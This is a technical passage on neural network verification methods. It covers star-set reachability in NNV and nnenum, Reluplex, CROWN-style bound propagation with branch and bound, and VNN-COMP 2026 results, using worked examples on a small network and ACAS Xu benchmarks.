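Later in 2019, Tran and colleagues adopted star sets, which avoid the polyhedral scheme's slow conversions. A star set stores a polyhedron in the network's input space, which usually has few dimensions, along with the affine map that maps it to the current layer. The idea came from the analysis of large linear systems, and NNV has used it ever since.

### The representation

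A star set in $n$ dimensions has a centre $c$, an $n \times m$ matrix $V$ whose columns are called basis vectors, and linear constraints on the $m$ weights in $\alpha$:

$$\Theta = \{\, c + V\alpha \;:\; P\alpha \le q \,\}.$$

An input region needs no calculation to become a star set. Take $c = 0$, let $V$ be the identity matrix and use the region's own inequalities as the constraints. The weights $\alpha$ are then simply the inputs. In the small network with two inputs and three hidden neurons, the first layer's weights and biases turn the square $[0, 2] \times [0, 2]$ into

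$$c = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -1 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_1, \alpha_2 \le 2.$$

This is a flat parallelogram in three-dimensional space, but its constraints still involve only two variables.

Every bounded convex polyhedron is a star set, so the new form does not describe any new shapes. What changes is the cost of working with them. Under an affine map,

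$$W(c + V\alpha) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)\alpha,$$

so the program multiplies $c$ and $V$ by $W$, adds $b$ to the centre and leaves the constraints alone. For a hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, this is a $50 \times 50$ matrix times a $50 \times 6$ one, about 15,000 multiplications. Cutting with a half-space $Hx \le g$ is just as simple. Substituting $x = c + V\alpha$ gives

$$(HV)\alpha \le g - Hc,$$

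which is one more row for $P$ and $q$. The condition that the second hidden neuron is active, $z_2 \ge 0$, becomes $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \ge 1$.

A zonotope is a star set whose only constraints are $-1 \le \alpha_j \le 1$. This makes it easy to find the range of coordinate $i$, which runs from $c_i - \sum_j |V_{ij}|$ to $c_i + \sum_j |V_{ij}|$. But a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, and cutting it usually destroys the symmetry. A triangle, for instance, is a star set but not a zonotope.

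| | Affine map | Cut by a half-space | Range of one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyhedron stored as inequalities | may require eliminating variables | one more inequality | linear program |
| Zonotope | matrix product | usually no longer a zonotope | a sum |
| Star set | matrix product | one more inequality | linear program |

A verifier that uses star sets still has to solve linear programs for two checks. To check whether neuron $i$ is unstable, it minimises and maximises $c_i + V_i\alpha$ subject to $P\alpha \le q$, where $V_i$ is the $i$-th row of $V$. To check whether a set intersects the unsafe region, it adds the region's inequalities to the constraints and tests whether any $\alpha$ satisfies them all. Most later work on star sets has focused on solving fewer of these linear programs.

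### Exact analysis and the inputs that cause a violation

Like the polyhedral scheme, the exact algorithm splits a star at each unstable neuron. One part keeps $c$ and $V$ and gains the constraint $c_i + V_i\alpha \ge 0$. The other gains the opposite constraint, and the algorithm sets the $i$-th entry of its $c$ and the $i$-th row of its $V$ to zero. With $N$ neurons, each final star has at most $N$ more constraints than the input region, and the number of variables never grows, so it stays at five for ACAS Xu.

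Because no step changes what $\alpha$ means, every output star still records which inputs produced it. Suppose that the $i$-th output star is $\{c_i + V_i\alpha : P_i\alpha \le q_i\}$ and the unsafe region is $Hy \le g$. The inputs that this star sends into the unsafe region are

$$\{\, c + V\alpha \;:\; P_i\alpha \le q_i, \;\; HV_i\alpha \le g - Hc_i \,\},$$

where $c$ and $V$ come from the original input star. The union over all output stars is the complete set of inputs that violate the property.

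Suppose $y_1 \ge 0.25$ is unsafe in the small network. The first output is positive on only one of the stars, where it equals $\alpha_2 - \alpha_1 - 1.5$. The violating inputs therefore satisfy $x_2 \ge x_1 + 1.75$ and form a triangle with corners $(0, 1.75)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(0.25, 2)$. The triangle covers 1/128 of the input square.

Tran and colleagues tried this on ACAS Xu with a property they designed to fail. They checked whether network $N_{2,8}$, over the input region of property 3, can give "clear of conflict" a score of at least 15.8 while giving "strong right" a score of at most 15.09. This happens on 60 of the 421 stars in the reachable set, and NNV computed the complete set of violating inputs in 0.99 seconds. A few random simulations will often find one counterexample, but an engineer needs the full set to see how much of the input region is affected, and can also use inputs from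 it to retrain the network.

### The triangle relaxation

The approximate algorithm keeps a single star per layer. At an unstable neuron with input $z$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, it replaces the bent line $y = \text{ReLU}(z)$ with the triangle

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The first two sides are the two branches of ReLU, and the third is the chord that joins the end points $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. No smaller convex set contains the graph of the function on this interval. Since $y$ is no longer an affine function of the existing weights, the program introduces a new weight $\alpha_{m+1}$ to stand for it, along with three constraints:

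$$\alpha_{m+1} \ge 0, \qquad \alpha_{m+1} \ge c_i + V_i\alpha, \qquad \alpha_{m+1} \le \frac{u(c_i + V_i\alpha - l)}{u - l}.$$

(The published pseudocode, Algorithm 3.2, has the wrong constant in the third constraint. It prints $ul(1 - c_i)/(u - l)$ where it needs $u(c_i - l)/(u - l)$. On the third hidden neuron of the small network, the printed version contradicts the second constraint for every input, so the star would be empty and any property would appear to hold. NNV's verdicts agree with those of other verifiers in the experiments below, so the error is probably only in print.)

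The two unstable neurons in the small network have ranges $[-3, 1]$ and $[-0.5, 3.5]$. Their triangles give

$$\max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 - 1) \le h_2 \le \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2 + 2), \qquad \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 0.5) \le h_3 \le \tfrac{7}{8}(x_1 + x_2).$$

The first output neuron receives $h_3 - 2x_1 - 1$. This is at most $0.875x_2 - 1.125x_1 - 1$, which reaches its maximum of 0.75 at $(0, 2)$. The true value of $h_3$ there is 1.5, but the chord's upper bound is 1.75. The second output neuron receives $2x_1 + 1 - h_2$. Its minimum is 0.5 at $(0, 0)$, where the true value of $h_2$ is 0 and the chord's upper bound is 0.5. Its maximum of 5 is exact.

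| Method | Range of $y_1$ | Range of $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $[0, 0.5]$ | $[1, 5]$ |
| Approximate star | $[0, 0.75]$ | $[0.5, 5]$ |
| Zonotope | $[-0.62, 0.75]$ | $[0.5, 5.25]$ |
| Lazy scheme (boxes) | $[0, 2.5]$ | $[0, 5]$ |

The star gives much tighter bounds on $y_1$ than the boxes because it preserves the dependence of $h_1$ and $h_3$ on the same $x_1$. Its bounds show that $y_1$ stays below 1, which boxes could not show without partitioning the input. The zonotope has to cover the ReLU graph with a parallelogram of area $-ul$, twice that of the star's triangle. Because its lower side slopes, the parallelogram also includes negative outputs, which ReLU never produces.

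The triangle can also lose information that the star preserves. Suppose the unsafe region is "$y_1 \ge 0.25$ and $y_2 \ge 3$". In the approximate star, $y_2 \ge 3$ implies $x_1 \ge 1$, so the first output neuron's input is at most $-0.375$ and its true output is zero. But across the whole star this neuron's input ranges over $[-3.5, 0.75]$, so it gets its own triangle, which allows an output of up to 0.55 at $-0.375$. The verifier therefore has to return "unknown". Splitting on this neuron would rule out the unsafe region, because the active half contains no input with $y_2 \ge 3$ and $y_1$ is zero in the inactive half.

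The approximate algorithm's running time comes mainly from solving linear programs, which grow from layer to layer. On an ACAS Xu network with all 300 hidden neurons unstable, the last linear programs would have 305 variables and 910 constraints. The exact algorithm's linear programs stay at five variables, but it may have to solve vastly more of them.

### ACAS Xu in 2019 and 2020

Tran and colleagues compared six methods on the 17 ACAS Xu problems that they had also given to the polyhedral scheme. One problem comes from property 1, five from property 2 and eleven from property 3, and the property holds in all 17. The "abstract domain" in the table is DeepPoly's, which bounds each unstable neuron with the chord and only one of the two lower sides.

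| Method | Cores | Proved, of 17 | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 1 | 17 | 42 to 5,986 s |
| Exact polyhedra | 90 | 10 | 233 to 2,759 s where it finished |
| Exact stars | 90 | 17 | 6.3 to 1,481 s |
| Approximate stars | 1 | 14 | 5.5 to 13.8 s |
| Abstract domain | 1 | 6 | 5.3 to 6.4 s |
| Zonotopes | 1 | 5 | 0.05 to 0.10 s |

The comparison with polyhedra isolates the effect of the set representation, since both methods split on the same neurons and ran on the same hardware. Stars were 36 to 80 times faster on the ten problems that both methods finished. The paper also reports that exact stars are on average 19 times faster than Reluplex, but that speedup comes mostly from using 90 cores. On a single core, exact stars took 790 seconds for property 3 on $N_{2,8}$, while Reluplex took 653.

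The abstract domain's running times are a poor guide to the speed of the original DeepPoly, because Tran and colleagues reimplemented it inside NNV, where it solves linear programs to find each neuron's range. The zonotope method is fast because it solves no linear programs. The number of proofs is a fairer comparison, and the third side of the triangle clearly increased it.

The difference was smaller on images. For five digit-recognition networks, Tran and colleagues looked for the largest change $\delta$ to all 784 pixels at once for which each method could still prove that the classification stays the same. For the network with 1,000 neurons in two layers, approximate stars reached 0.0089, the abstract domain 0.0084 and zonotopes 0.0072. For two networks with a single hidden layer, all three gave identical values. Exact stars produced a result only on the smallest network, with 140 neurons.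 They proved robustness up to 0.0058, compared with 0.0048 for approximate stars, and ran out of memory beyond that.

The 2020 *NNV* paper reported a broader test of properties 3 and 4 on all 45 networks, run on four cores of a desktop computer. The tools added to the comparison were Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and ReluVal, which computes interval bounds and splits the input region wherever they are too loose.

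| Method | Property 3: proved / refuted / unknown | Total time | Property 4: proved / refuted / unknown | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 42 / 3 / 0 | 28,454 s | 42 / 3 / 0 | 11,880 s |
| Marabou | 42 / 3 / 0 | 19,466 s | 42 / 3 / 0 | 8,470 s |
| Exact stars | 42 / 3 / 0 | 1,371 s | 42 / 3 / 0 | 470 s |
| ReluVal | 42 / 3 / 0 | 416 s | 42 / 3 / 0 | 27 s |
| Approximate stars | 29 / 0 / 16 | 52 s | 32 / 0 / 13 | 19 s |
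| Abstract domain | 10 / 0 / 35 | 72 s | 0 / 0 / 45 | 7 s |
| Zonotopes | 2 / 0 / 43 | 3 s | 1 / 0 / 44 | 5 s |

(The paper reverses its labels when explaining them. It defines "UNSAT" as unsafe, but in its table "UNSAT" means that the property holds. The text also gives the abstract domain's number of proofs for property 3 as 19, not 10.) Katz and colleagues had not applied these properties to the three refuted networks.

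Exact stars were now more than 20 times faster than Reluplex on ordinary hardware, but ReluVal was faster still, by a factor of three on property 3 and 17 on property 4. ReluVal never builds the reachable set, and computing it exactly is a lot of unnecessary work for someone who only wants a verdict. The approximate star method had better times than ReluVal but left 13 true instances of property 3 and ten of property 4 undecided.

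### Solving fewer linear programs

The 2020 version of NNV already avoided some linear programs by first estimating each neuron's range from the ranges of the individual weights. If $\alpha_j$ lies between $a_j$ and $b_j$, then $c_i + V_i\alpha$ is at most

$$c_i + \sum_j \max(V_{ij}a_j,\; V_{ij}b_j),$$

and the corresponding sum of minima gives a lower bound. This amounts to putting a zonotope around the star. If the estimate shows that the neuron is always active or always inactive, no linear program is needed. Verification researchers call this a zonotope pre-filter. It leaves the exact result unchanged, because the program falls back on linear programming whenever the estimate is inconclusive.

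*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea in a new tool, nnenum. The zonotope pre-filter becomes less accurate as the analysis proceeds, because each split adds a constraint to the star that the zonotope cannot represent. nnenum therefore shrinks the ranges of the weights after each split, a step called contraction.

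In the small network, the half with $z_2 \ge 0$ has the constraint $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \ge 1$. If the program ignores this constraint, both weights still range over $[0, 2]$, and the estimate for the third neuron is $[-0.5, 3.5]$, which doesn't show whether the neuron is always active. The smallest box around the part of the square that satisfies the constraint has $\alpha_1 \in [1, 2]$ and $\alpha_2 \in [0, 1]$. With this box, the estimate becomes $[0.5, 2.5]$, so the neuron is always active. The program can find the box with elementary geometry as long as it considers only the newest constraint. Bak and colleagues also tried using linear programming to compute the tightest box around the region that satisfies all the constraints, which was more accurate but slower overall.

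Where the pre-filter fails, nnenum halves the remaining work by using a sample point that each star carries through the layers. In the other half of the square, where $z_2 < 0$, the point $(1, 1)$ gives $z_3 = 1.5$, so the third neuron can be positive. Only the minimum is still unknown, and one linear program finds that it is $-0.5$.

The nnenum tool also follows each star to the output before going back for the next, rather than working layer by layer, so it often finds a violation early.

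Bak and colleagues tested each change on 180 problems (properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks), with a limit of ten minutes per problem on a laptop. The program solved about 90 of them when it went layer by layer. Depth-first search raised this to about 120, and the pre-filter with sample points raised it to about 145. With contraction and twelve parallel threads, nnenum solved all 180, which no other tool in the comparison did. On property 9, NNV and nnenum both explored 338,600 paths through the network (one per pattern of active neurons). NNV took 12,576 seconds and nnenum took 88, so the gain came entirely from faster processing of each path.

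The approximate star proved 14 of the 17 problems in 2019, but only 68 of the 180 in this comparison. Exact analysis also solved those 68 quickly. The largest difference was 3.1 seconds for nnenum's exact mode against 1.2 seconds for the approximate star. A single over-approximating set therefore had little advantage over exact analysis on ACAS Xu.

nnenum's exact mode still has to visit every path, however far the outputs are from the unsafe region. Property 7 covers the entire input space of its network, and nnenum went through hundreds of millions of paths in 5,948 seconds before it came across a violation. Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, took 804. The next version, which *nnenum* (2021) describes, uses abstraction refinement. It tries a quick over-approximation on the rest of the network and splits only if that fails to prove the property.

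Relaxed stars instead reduce the number of linear programs by making the approximate algorithm less precise. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) introduced them for networks that classify every pixel of an image and so have very large layers. VeriVITAL, which develops NNV, describes a relaxation factor between 0 and 1 in its documentation, *Star Set Reachability*. At 0, NNV solves linear programs for every neuron's bounds, and at 1 it uses only estimates. In between, it can solve linear programs only for the neurons with the widest estimated ranges or the largest triangles. The result is still sound because bounds that are too wide only make the triangle larger.

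The estimate can be much less precise than linear programming. For the first output neuron of the small network, the estimated range is $[-5, 2.5]$, while linear programming gives $[-3.5, 0.75]$. The triangle built on the estimate allows $y_1$ to reach 1.92, so skipping the linear programs for this one neuron changes the result from a proof that $y_1$ stays below 1 to "unknown".

### From NNV 1.0 to NNV3

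The 2020 NNV toolbox could analyse convolutional networks and closed-loop systems in which a network controls a plant. Version 2.0, released in 2023, added recurrent networks, relaxed stars and support for the standard file formats ONNX and VNNLIB. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, September 2026) presents the third version, which treats its set types as instances of one template, the star set $\{c + V\alpha : P\alpha \le q\}$, whose centre and basis vectors may be arrays of any shape.

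For an image, the centre is the nominal image and each basis vector is another image that represents one way the nominal image can change. Convolution and average pooling are affine, so NNV applies them to each of these images and leaves the constraints unchanged. As before, ReLU requires either splitting the set or bounding the ReLU function with a triangle. Video adds a dimension for the frames. The graph version also stores the connections between nodes. Another variant takes its basis vectors from uncertain network weights instead of uncertain inputs.

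The graph extension is the most directly relevant of these to cyber-physical systems. Graph neural networks can replace the slow numerical solvers that compute power flow in a grid. Tumlin and colleagues analysed three types of such networks on a standard 24-node test grid. They let the active and reactive power at the nodes vary by between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$, and checked whether the predicted voltages stayed within their limits. They present this as a demonstration of feasibility, not a study of scalability. In the video test, which was also small, NNV3 analysed a classifier of four-frame clips of handwritten digits. It proved robustness for seven of ten clips at each of three perturbation sizes, in about 36 seconds per clip, and could not decide the other three.

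NNV3 also has a probabilistic mode, with a weaker guarantee, for networks too large for sound analysis. According to Tumlin and colleagues, NNV3 does not yet handle attention layers, although NNV's online documentation lists vision transformers among the supported networks.

Tumlin and colleagues returned to ACAS Xu with 20 instances each of properties 3 and 4 and a limit of 900 seconds per instance. They compared three of NNV3's methods with the AI Verification Library from MathWorks, which makes MATLAB. For properties of this form, the library offers only interval bounds. The relaxed star in the table skips half of the linear programs.

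| Property | Method | Proved | Refuted | Unknown | Timed out | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Exact stars | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58.2 s |
| 3 | Approximate stars | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 s |
| 3 | Relaxed stars | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 s |
| 3 | MathWorks library | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0.06 s |
| 4 | Exact stars | 9 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 84.0 s |
| 4 | Approximate stars | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.90 s |
| 4 | Relaxed stars | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 s |
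| 4 | MathWorks library | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0 | 0.07 s |

The mean times for exact stars must exclude the timeouts, because nine 900-second runs alone would raise the average over 20 instances to 405 seconds. The refutations by approximate and relaxed stars must come from concrete counterexamples that NNV found by running the network. On property 3, approximate stars proved at least two instances that exact stars did not finish. Relaxation was a poor tradeoff here, since it saved 0.4 seconds per instance and lost nine of the ten proofs.

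The timeouts are odd because in 2020 exact stars decided property 3 on all 45 networks in an average of 30 seconds each, on four cores of an older machine. The settings of the 2026 experiment are therefore a likelier cause than any limit of the method. Either way, the 2026 results are far behind those of nnenum, which had solved every instance of both properties within ten minutes six years earlier. Tumlin and colleagues acknowledge that specialised tools may outperform NNV on particular benchmarks, and present its breadth as the main advantage.

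According to the team's entry in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), NNV starts with either exact analysis or one of the over-approximations, depending on the size of the network and its input. The team is also developing n2v, a Python successor for users who do not work in MATLAB.

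## Proving a property without computing the whole reachable set

Deciding one property takes less information than the reachable set contains. Suppose we want to prove that the small network's first output, $y_1$, stays below 0.6 for all inputs in the square $[0, 2] \times [0, 2]$. Any sound upper bound on $y_1$ below 0.6 is enough, and the bound can be loose wherever $y_1$ stays well below 0.6. In the right half of the square, where $x_1 \ge 1$, $h_1$ is at least 2.5 and $h_3$ is at most 3.5, so interval arithmetic gives $y_1 \le 0.5$, which proves the property for that half. An exact method would still split that half along the line $x_1 - x_2 = 1$ and compute the image of each part.

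On ACAS Xu, a verifier can also ignore some of the outputs. It can prove property 4 on part of the input region by finding one advisory that scores lower than clear of conflict throughout that part.

### Constraint solving with Reluplex

Reluplex treats a counterexample as a solution to a system of constraints and searches for one. Katz and colleagues write the input region, the layers and the negated property as linear equations and inequalities, except for the ReLUs. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, can solve the linear part. Each ReLU neuron has a variable $v^b$ for its input and a variable $v^f$ for its output, with the requirement that $v^f = \max(0, v^b)$.

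Reluplex lets variables violate this requirement temporarily and repairs the violations one at a time, just as simplex repairs variables that are outside their limits. The obvious alternative, considering two cases for every neuron, would need up to $2^{300}$ linear programs for an ACAS Xu network.

The paper's example is a network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, and their sum as output. The question is whether an input in $[0, 1]$ can give an output in $[0.5, 1]$. All variables start at 0. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The sum no longer adds up, so it raises the first neuron's output to 0.5 as well. That neuron now has input 0 and output 0.5, which ReLU does not allow, so Reluplex raises its input to 0.5. The equations then force $x = 0.5$ and give the second neuron an input of $-0.5$, for which its output of 0 is already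 correct. This is a solution, and Reluplex found it without considering any cases. (The paper describes this network's output as always identical to its input. The equations actually give $|x|$, which equals $x$ on the interval in question.)

Repairs sometimes keep undoing each other, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each neuron and splits on a neuron at its fifth repair. One branch has $v^b \ge 0$ and the other has $v^b \le 0$. The new limit tightens the limits on other variables, which often shows that further neurons are always active or always inactive. If a variable's lower limit exceeds its upper limit, the branch contains no solution. Reluplex then works out which split caused the contradiction. If the fifth of eight splits was responsible, it can discard the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

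Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, all of which had solutions, with a four-hour limit per query. Of four solvers for logical constraints, two solved none and the other two solved two each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and timed out whenever it had to split a query into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

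The ten ACAS Xu properties were much harder. For property 3, Reluplex needed 52,080 splits across 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network, and each split took about half a second. For property 1, it took an average of 2.7 hours per network on 41 networks and timed out on the other four. It also timed out on property 7. Later verifiers mostly consider far more cases but use far less computing time on each.

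### Bounds from pairs of lines

Linear bound propagation makes each case cheap because it needs no linear programs. The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. For an unstable neuron whose input $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, it uses one line below the ReLU function and one above:

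$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

CROWN and the star set use the same upper bound, the chord that forms the top of the star set's triangle. For the lower bound, the star set keeps both lower sides of the triangle, while CROWN keeps a single line through the origin.

To find an upper bound on an output, CROWN starts at that output and works backwards. It replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. It then writes the neurons' inputs in terms of the previous layer and repeats until only the network's inputs are left. In the small network, $h_3$ enters the first output neuron with a positive coefficient, so CROWN uses its upper line and arrives at the same expression as the approximate star:

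$$y_1 \text{'s input} \;\le\; -1.125x_1 + 0.875x_2 - 1.$$

A linear function over a box reaches its maximum at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients determine which one. Here the corner is $(0, 2)$, which gives a bound of 0.75. Running the same procedure from each hidden neuron in turn gives that neuron's range, $l$ to $u$.

The method also works for curved activation functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, as long as one line bounds the curve from above and another bounds it from below. Exact enumeration of linear pieces has no equivalent for those functions.

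### Choosing the slopes

Every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, but some give much better bounds than others. For the lower bound on the input to $y_1$, setting the third neuron's slope to 0 gives $-5$, and setting it to 1 gives $-3.5$, which is exact. For the upper bound on $y_2$, setting the second neuron's slope to $\alpha$ gives $5 + \alpha$, so $\alpha = 0$ is best.

The best slope can also lie between 0 and 1. For example, a later layer could easily form $\text{ReLU}(z) - z/2$, whose true minimum for $z$ between $-3$ and 1 is 0. A slope of 0 gives a lower bound of $-0.5$, a slope of 1 gives $-1.5$, and a slope of $\tfrac12$ gives exactly 0.

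An optimised version, α-CROWN, therefore improves the slopes step by step with gradient ascent, much as a network is trained. It can stop at any time because the current slopes always give a valid bound. If the ranges of the hidden neurons stay fixed, linear programming duality implies that the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program over the full triangles, so using a single lower line need not reduce accuracy.

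### Branch and bound

The bound of 0.75 is still too high to prove that $y_1$ stays below 0.6. The whole gap between the bound and the true maximum of 0.5 comes from the third hidden neuron's chord, which is 0.25 too high at $(0, 2)$. Splitting on that neuron removes it:

| Case | $h_3$ | Input to $y_1$ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | at most $0.875(x_1 + x_2)$ | at most $-1.125x_1 + 0.875x_2 - 1$ | 0.75 |
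| Third neuron active | $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ | $-x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ | 0.5 |
| Third neuron inactive | 0 | $-2x_1 - 1$ | $-1$ |

The ReLU function is a straight line in each half, so it needs no approximation. Both bounds are below 0.6, which proves the property with one split.

In branch and bound, the verifier keeps a list of subproblems and computes a bound for each. It deletes those whose bound proves the property and splits the rest. It stops if it finds an input that violates the property. With $k$ unstable neurons, it may still have to examine $2^k$ cases, but it splits only where the bound is too loose, whereas exact reachability splits every piece at every fold in the activation function.

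Splitting on the wrong neuron wastes computation. Suppose the verifier had first split on the second hidden neuron, which does not affect $y_1$. The half where it is inactive still contains $(0, 2)$, so the bound there remains 0.75. The half where it is active requires $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1$, which excludes that corner. But plain CROWN cannot use this constraint, so it maximises over the whole square and gets 0.75 again.

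Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) solved this problem in *Beta-CROWN*. For a split constraint $z_2 \ge 0$, their method adds $\beta z_2$ to the upper bound, where $\beta \ge 0$. Inputs that satisfy the constraint can only raise the expression, so the result is a valid bound for every such $\beta$. In the example, the expression becomes

$$(-1.125 + \beta)x_1 + (0.875 - \beta)x_2 - 1 - \beta.$$

Its maximum over the square is 0.75 for $\beta = 0$, $-0.75$ for $\beta = 0.5$ and $-2.125$ for $\beta = 1.125$. The last is the lowest maximum that any $\beta$ gives, and a linear program that included the constraint would give the same value. The verifier tunes $\beta$ along with the slopes, so it benefits from the constraint without solving a linear program.

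A verifier can also split the input region. Cutting the square at $x_2 = 1$ proves the property immediately. In the upper half, the third neuron is always active and the bound is 0.5, while in the lower half the bound is about $-0.17$. Cutting at $x_1 = 1$ does not prove it, because the bound in the left half is still 0.67. Splitting inputs works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. For an image with thousands of pixels, halving the range of one pixel barely changes the bound, so verifiers split on neurons instead. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits on inputs or neurons depending on the size of the problem.

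Constraint solving and bound propagation have since partly merged. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, analyses conflicts as Reluplex does and records them, but it rules out cases by bounding the network. α,β-CROWN combines the methods above and adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that exclude combinations of neuron states the relaxation would otherwise allow. For smaller networks, it can still pass the problem and the tight bounds it has already computed to a mixed-integer optimiser such as Gurobi.

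### Thousands of subproblems at once

Bound propagation suits graphics processors, which are fast when they can apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Every subproblem requires multiplying by the same weight matrices in the same order, and only the neuron ranges, slopes and multipliers differ. A verifier can therefore stack thousands of subproblems into one large array and bound them all in a single backward pass. For an ACAS Xu network, the lower and upper bounds of 300 neurons in 10,000 subproblems take up 24 megabytes at single precision.

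Polyhedra and star sets are much less uniform. One star may have three extra constraints and another forty, so their linear programs take different numbers of steps. Processor cores can handle this because each runs independently, but there are only dozens of them and their loads are uneven, whereas subproblems in a batch all take the same time. Both approaches start slowly, with only one problem to work on, but twelve rounds of splitting can turn it into 4,096.

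Subproblems that are quick to solve can become very numerous. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a results table from December 2025, lists 142 million subproblems for α,β-CROWN on a benchmark where it proved 40 properties. A newer method, Clip-and-Verify, proved the same number with 5.3 million subproblems, but it took only 27% less time because each subproblem took about 20 times as long.

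Memory is the other constraint. Each subproblem for a large image network needs much more memory than one for ACAS Xu, so fewer fit on the processor at once. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* addresses this by dividing one proof into a sequence of smaller ones that an existing verifier can handle separately.

### The 2026 competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition tests verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports results for 13 tools. Each team chose one of three types of machine, one with 64 processor threads and two with a graphics processor.

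An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets none for "unknown". There is no bonus for speed. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. With 24 benchmarks in the regular track, the maximum is 2,400. The time limits on one benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances covering all ten properties, so each instance gets 116 seconds.

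| Tool | Main approach | Regular-track score | ACAS Xu solved, of 186 | Certified training solved, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | bound propagation, branch and bound | 2344.0 | 186 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | several, including branch and bound | 2278.6 | 186 | 33 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1813.6 | 186 | 16 |
| NeuralSAT | conflict learning with bounds | 1725.5 | 183 | 20 |
| NNV | star sets | 1149.5 | 177 | 3 |
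| n2v | star sets | 984.5 | 118 | 4 |
| SuperSimple | α-CROWN without splitting | 665.3 | 92 | 11 |
| nnenum | star sets with refinement | 489.3 | 183 | did not enter |

SuperSimple is a useful baseline because its author left out branch and bound on purpose. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and stops if neither proves the property. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 instances where the property holds, while α,β-CROWN proved all of them. But on a malware-classification benchmark, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, so branching was almost unnecessary there.

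Verification has become much faster since Reluplex. The first 45 ACAS Xu instances on the results list all hold, so they must be tests of property 1, the only property for which that is true. PyRAT proved each of them in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, while Reluplex needed hours per network and never finished four of them. PyRAT had a graphics processor and Reluplex did not, but hardware alone does not explain a speedup of several thousand times.

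The scores are less reliable as a ranking of methods. nnenum solved almost as many ACAS Xu instances as the leaders, but it entered only half of the benchmarks and lost many points to wrong answers. NNV and its Python successor n2v both use star sets, yet NNV proved 130 ACAS Xu instances and n2v only 80. NNV's total may include results from its probabilistic mode, which the published counts do not separate from proofs.

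Vibecheck came second in its first competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who also work on nnenum, describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code from their instructions. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with Opus 4.8, over two months. The program combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they call "maybe new". It tied for first place on ACAS Xu, gave no wrong answers in the regular track and finished 65 points behind α,β-CROWN, which builds on eight years of research. Most of Vibecheck's methods had already been published, and its result suggests that a team no longer needs several years to turn such methods into a competitive tool.

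### Where verifiers get stuck

ACAS Xu no longer separates the best tools, but the certified-training benchmark does. This benchmark consists of image classifiers that their developers trained specifically to be easy to verify. Its author, Konstantin Kaulen, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The tool failed to decide 2,994 of the 60,000, or about 5%. Kaulen then chose ten instances per network: two that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100, three that took 100 to 1,000 and three that timed out.

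α,β-CROWN solved 38 of these 60 instances in the competition, or 63%, with an average limit of six minutes. This was the best result, even though 18 of the instances were there precisely because α,β-CROWN had failed on them. The 63% is therefore a measure of progress on difficult cases, and the 5% is a better guide to how often a user would be left without an answer.

Even a small share of timeouts can prevent a useful comparison. Kaulen considered two networks that differ only in width, on a standard image dataset at the smaller perturbation size.

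| Network | Accuracy on unmodified images | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The standard network looks more robust because the verifier proved more of its images robust. But if most of the images that timed out are also robust, the wide network is more robust. A timeout leaves this unresolved, so a developer who picks the network with more proofs may be picking the one that is easier to analyse.

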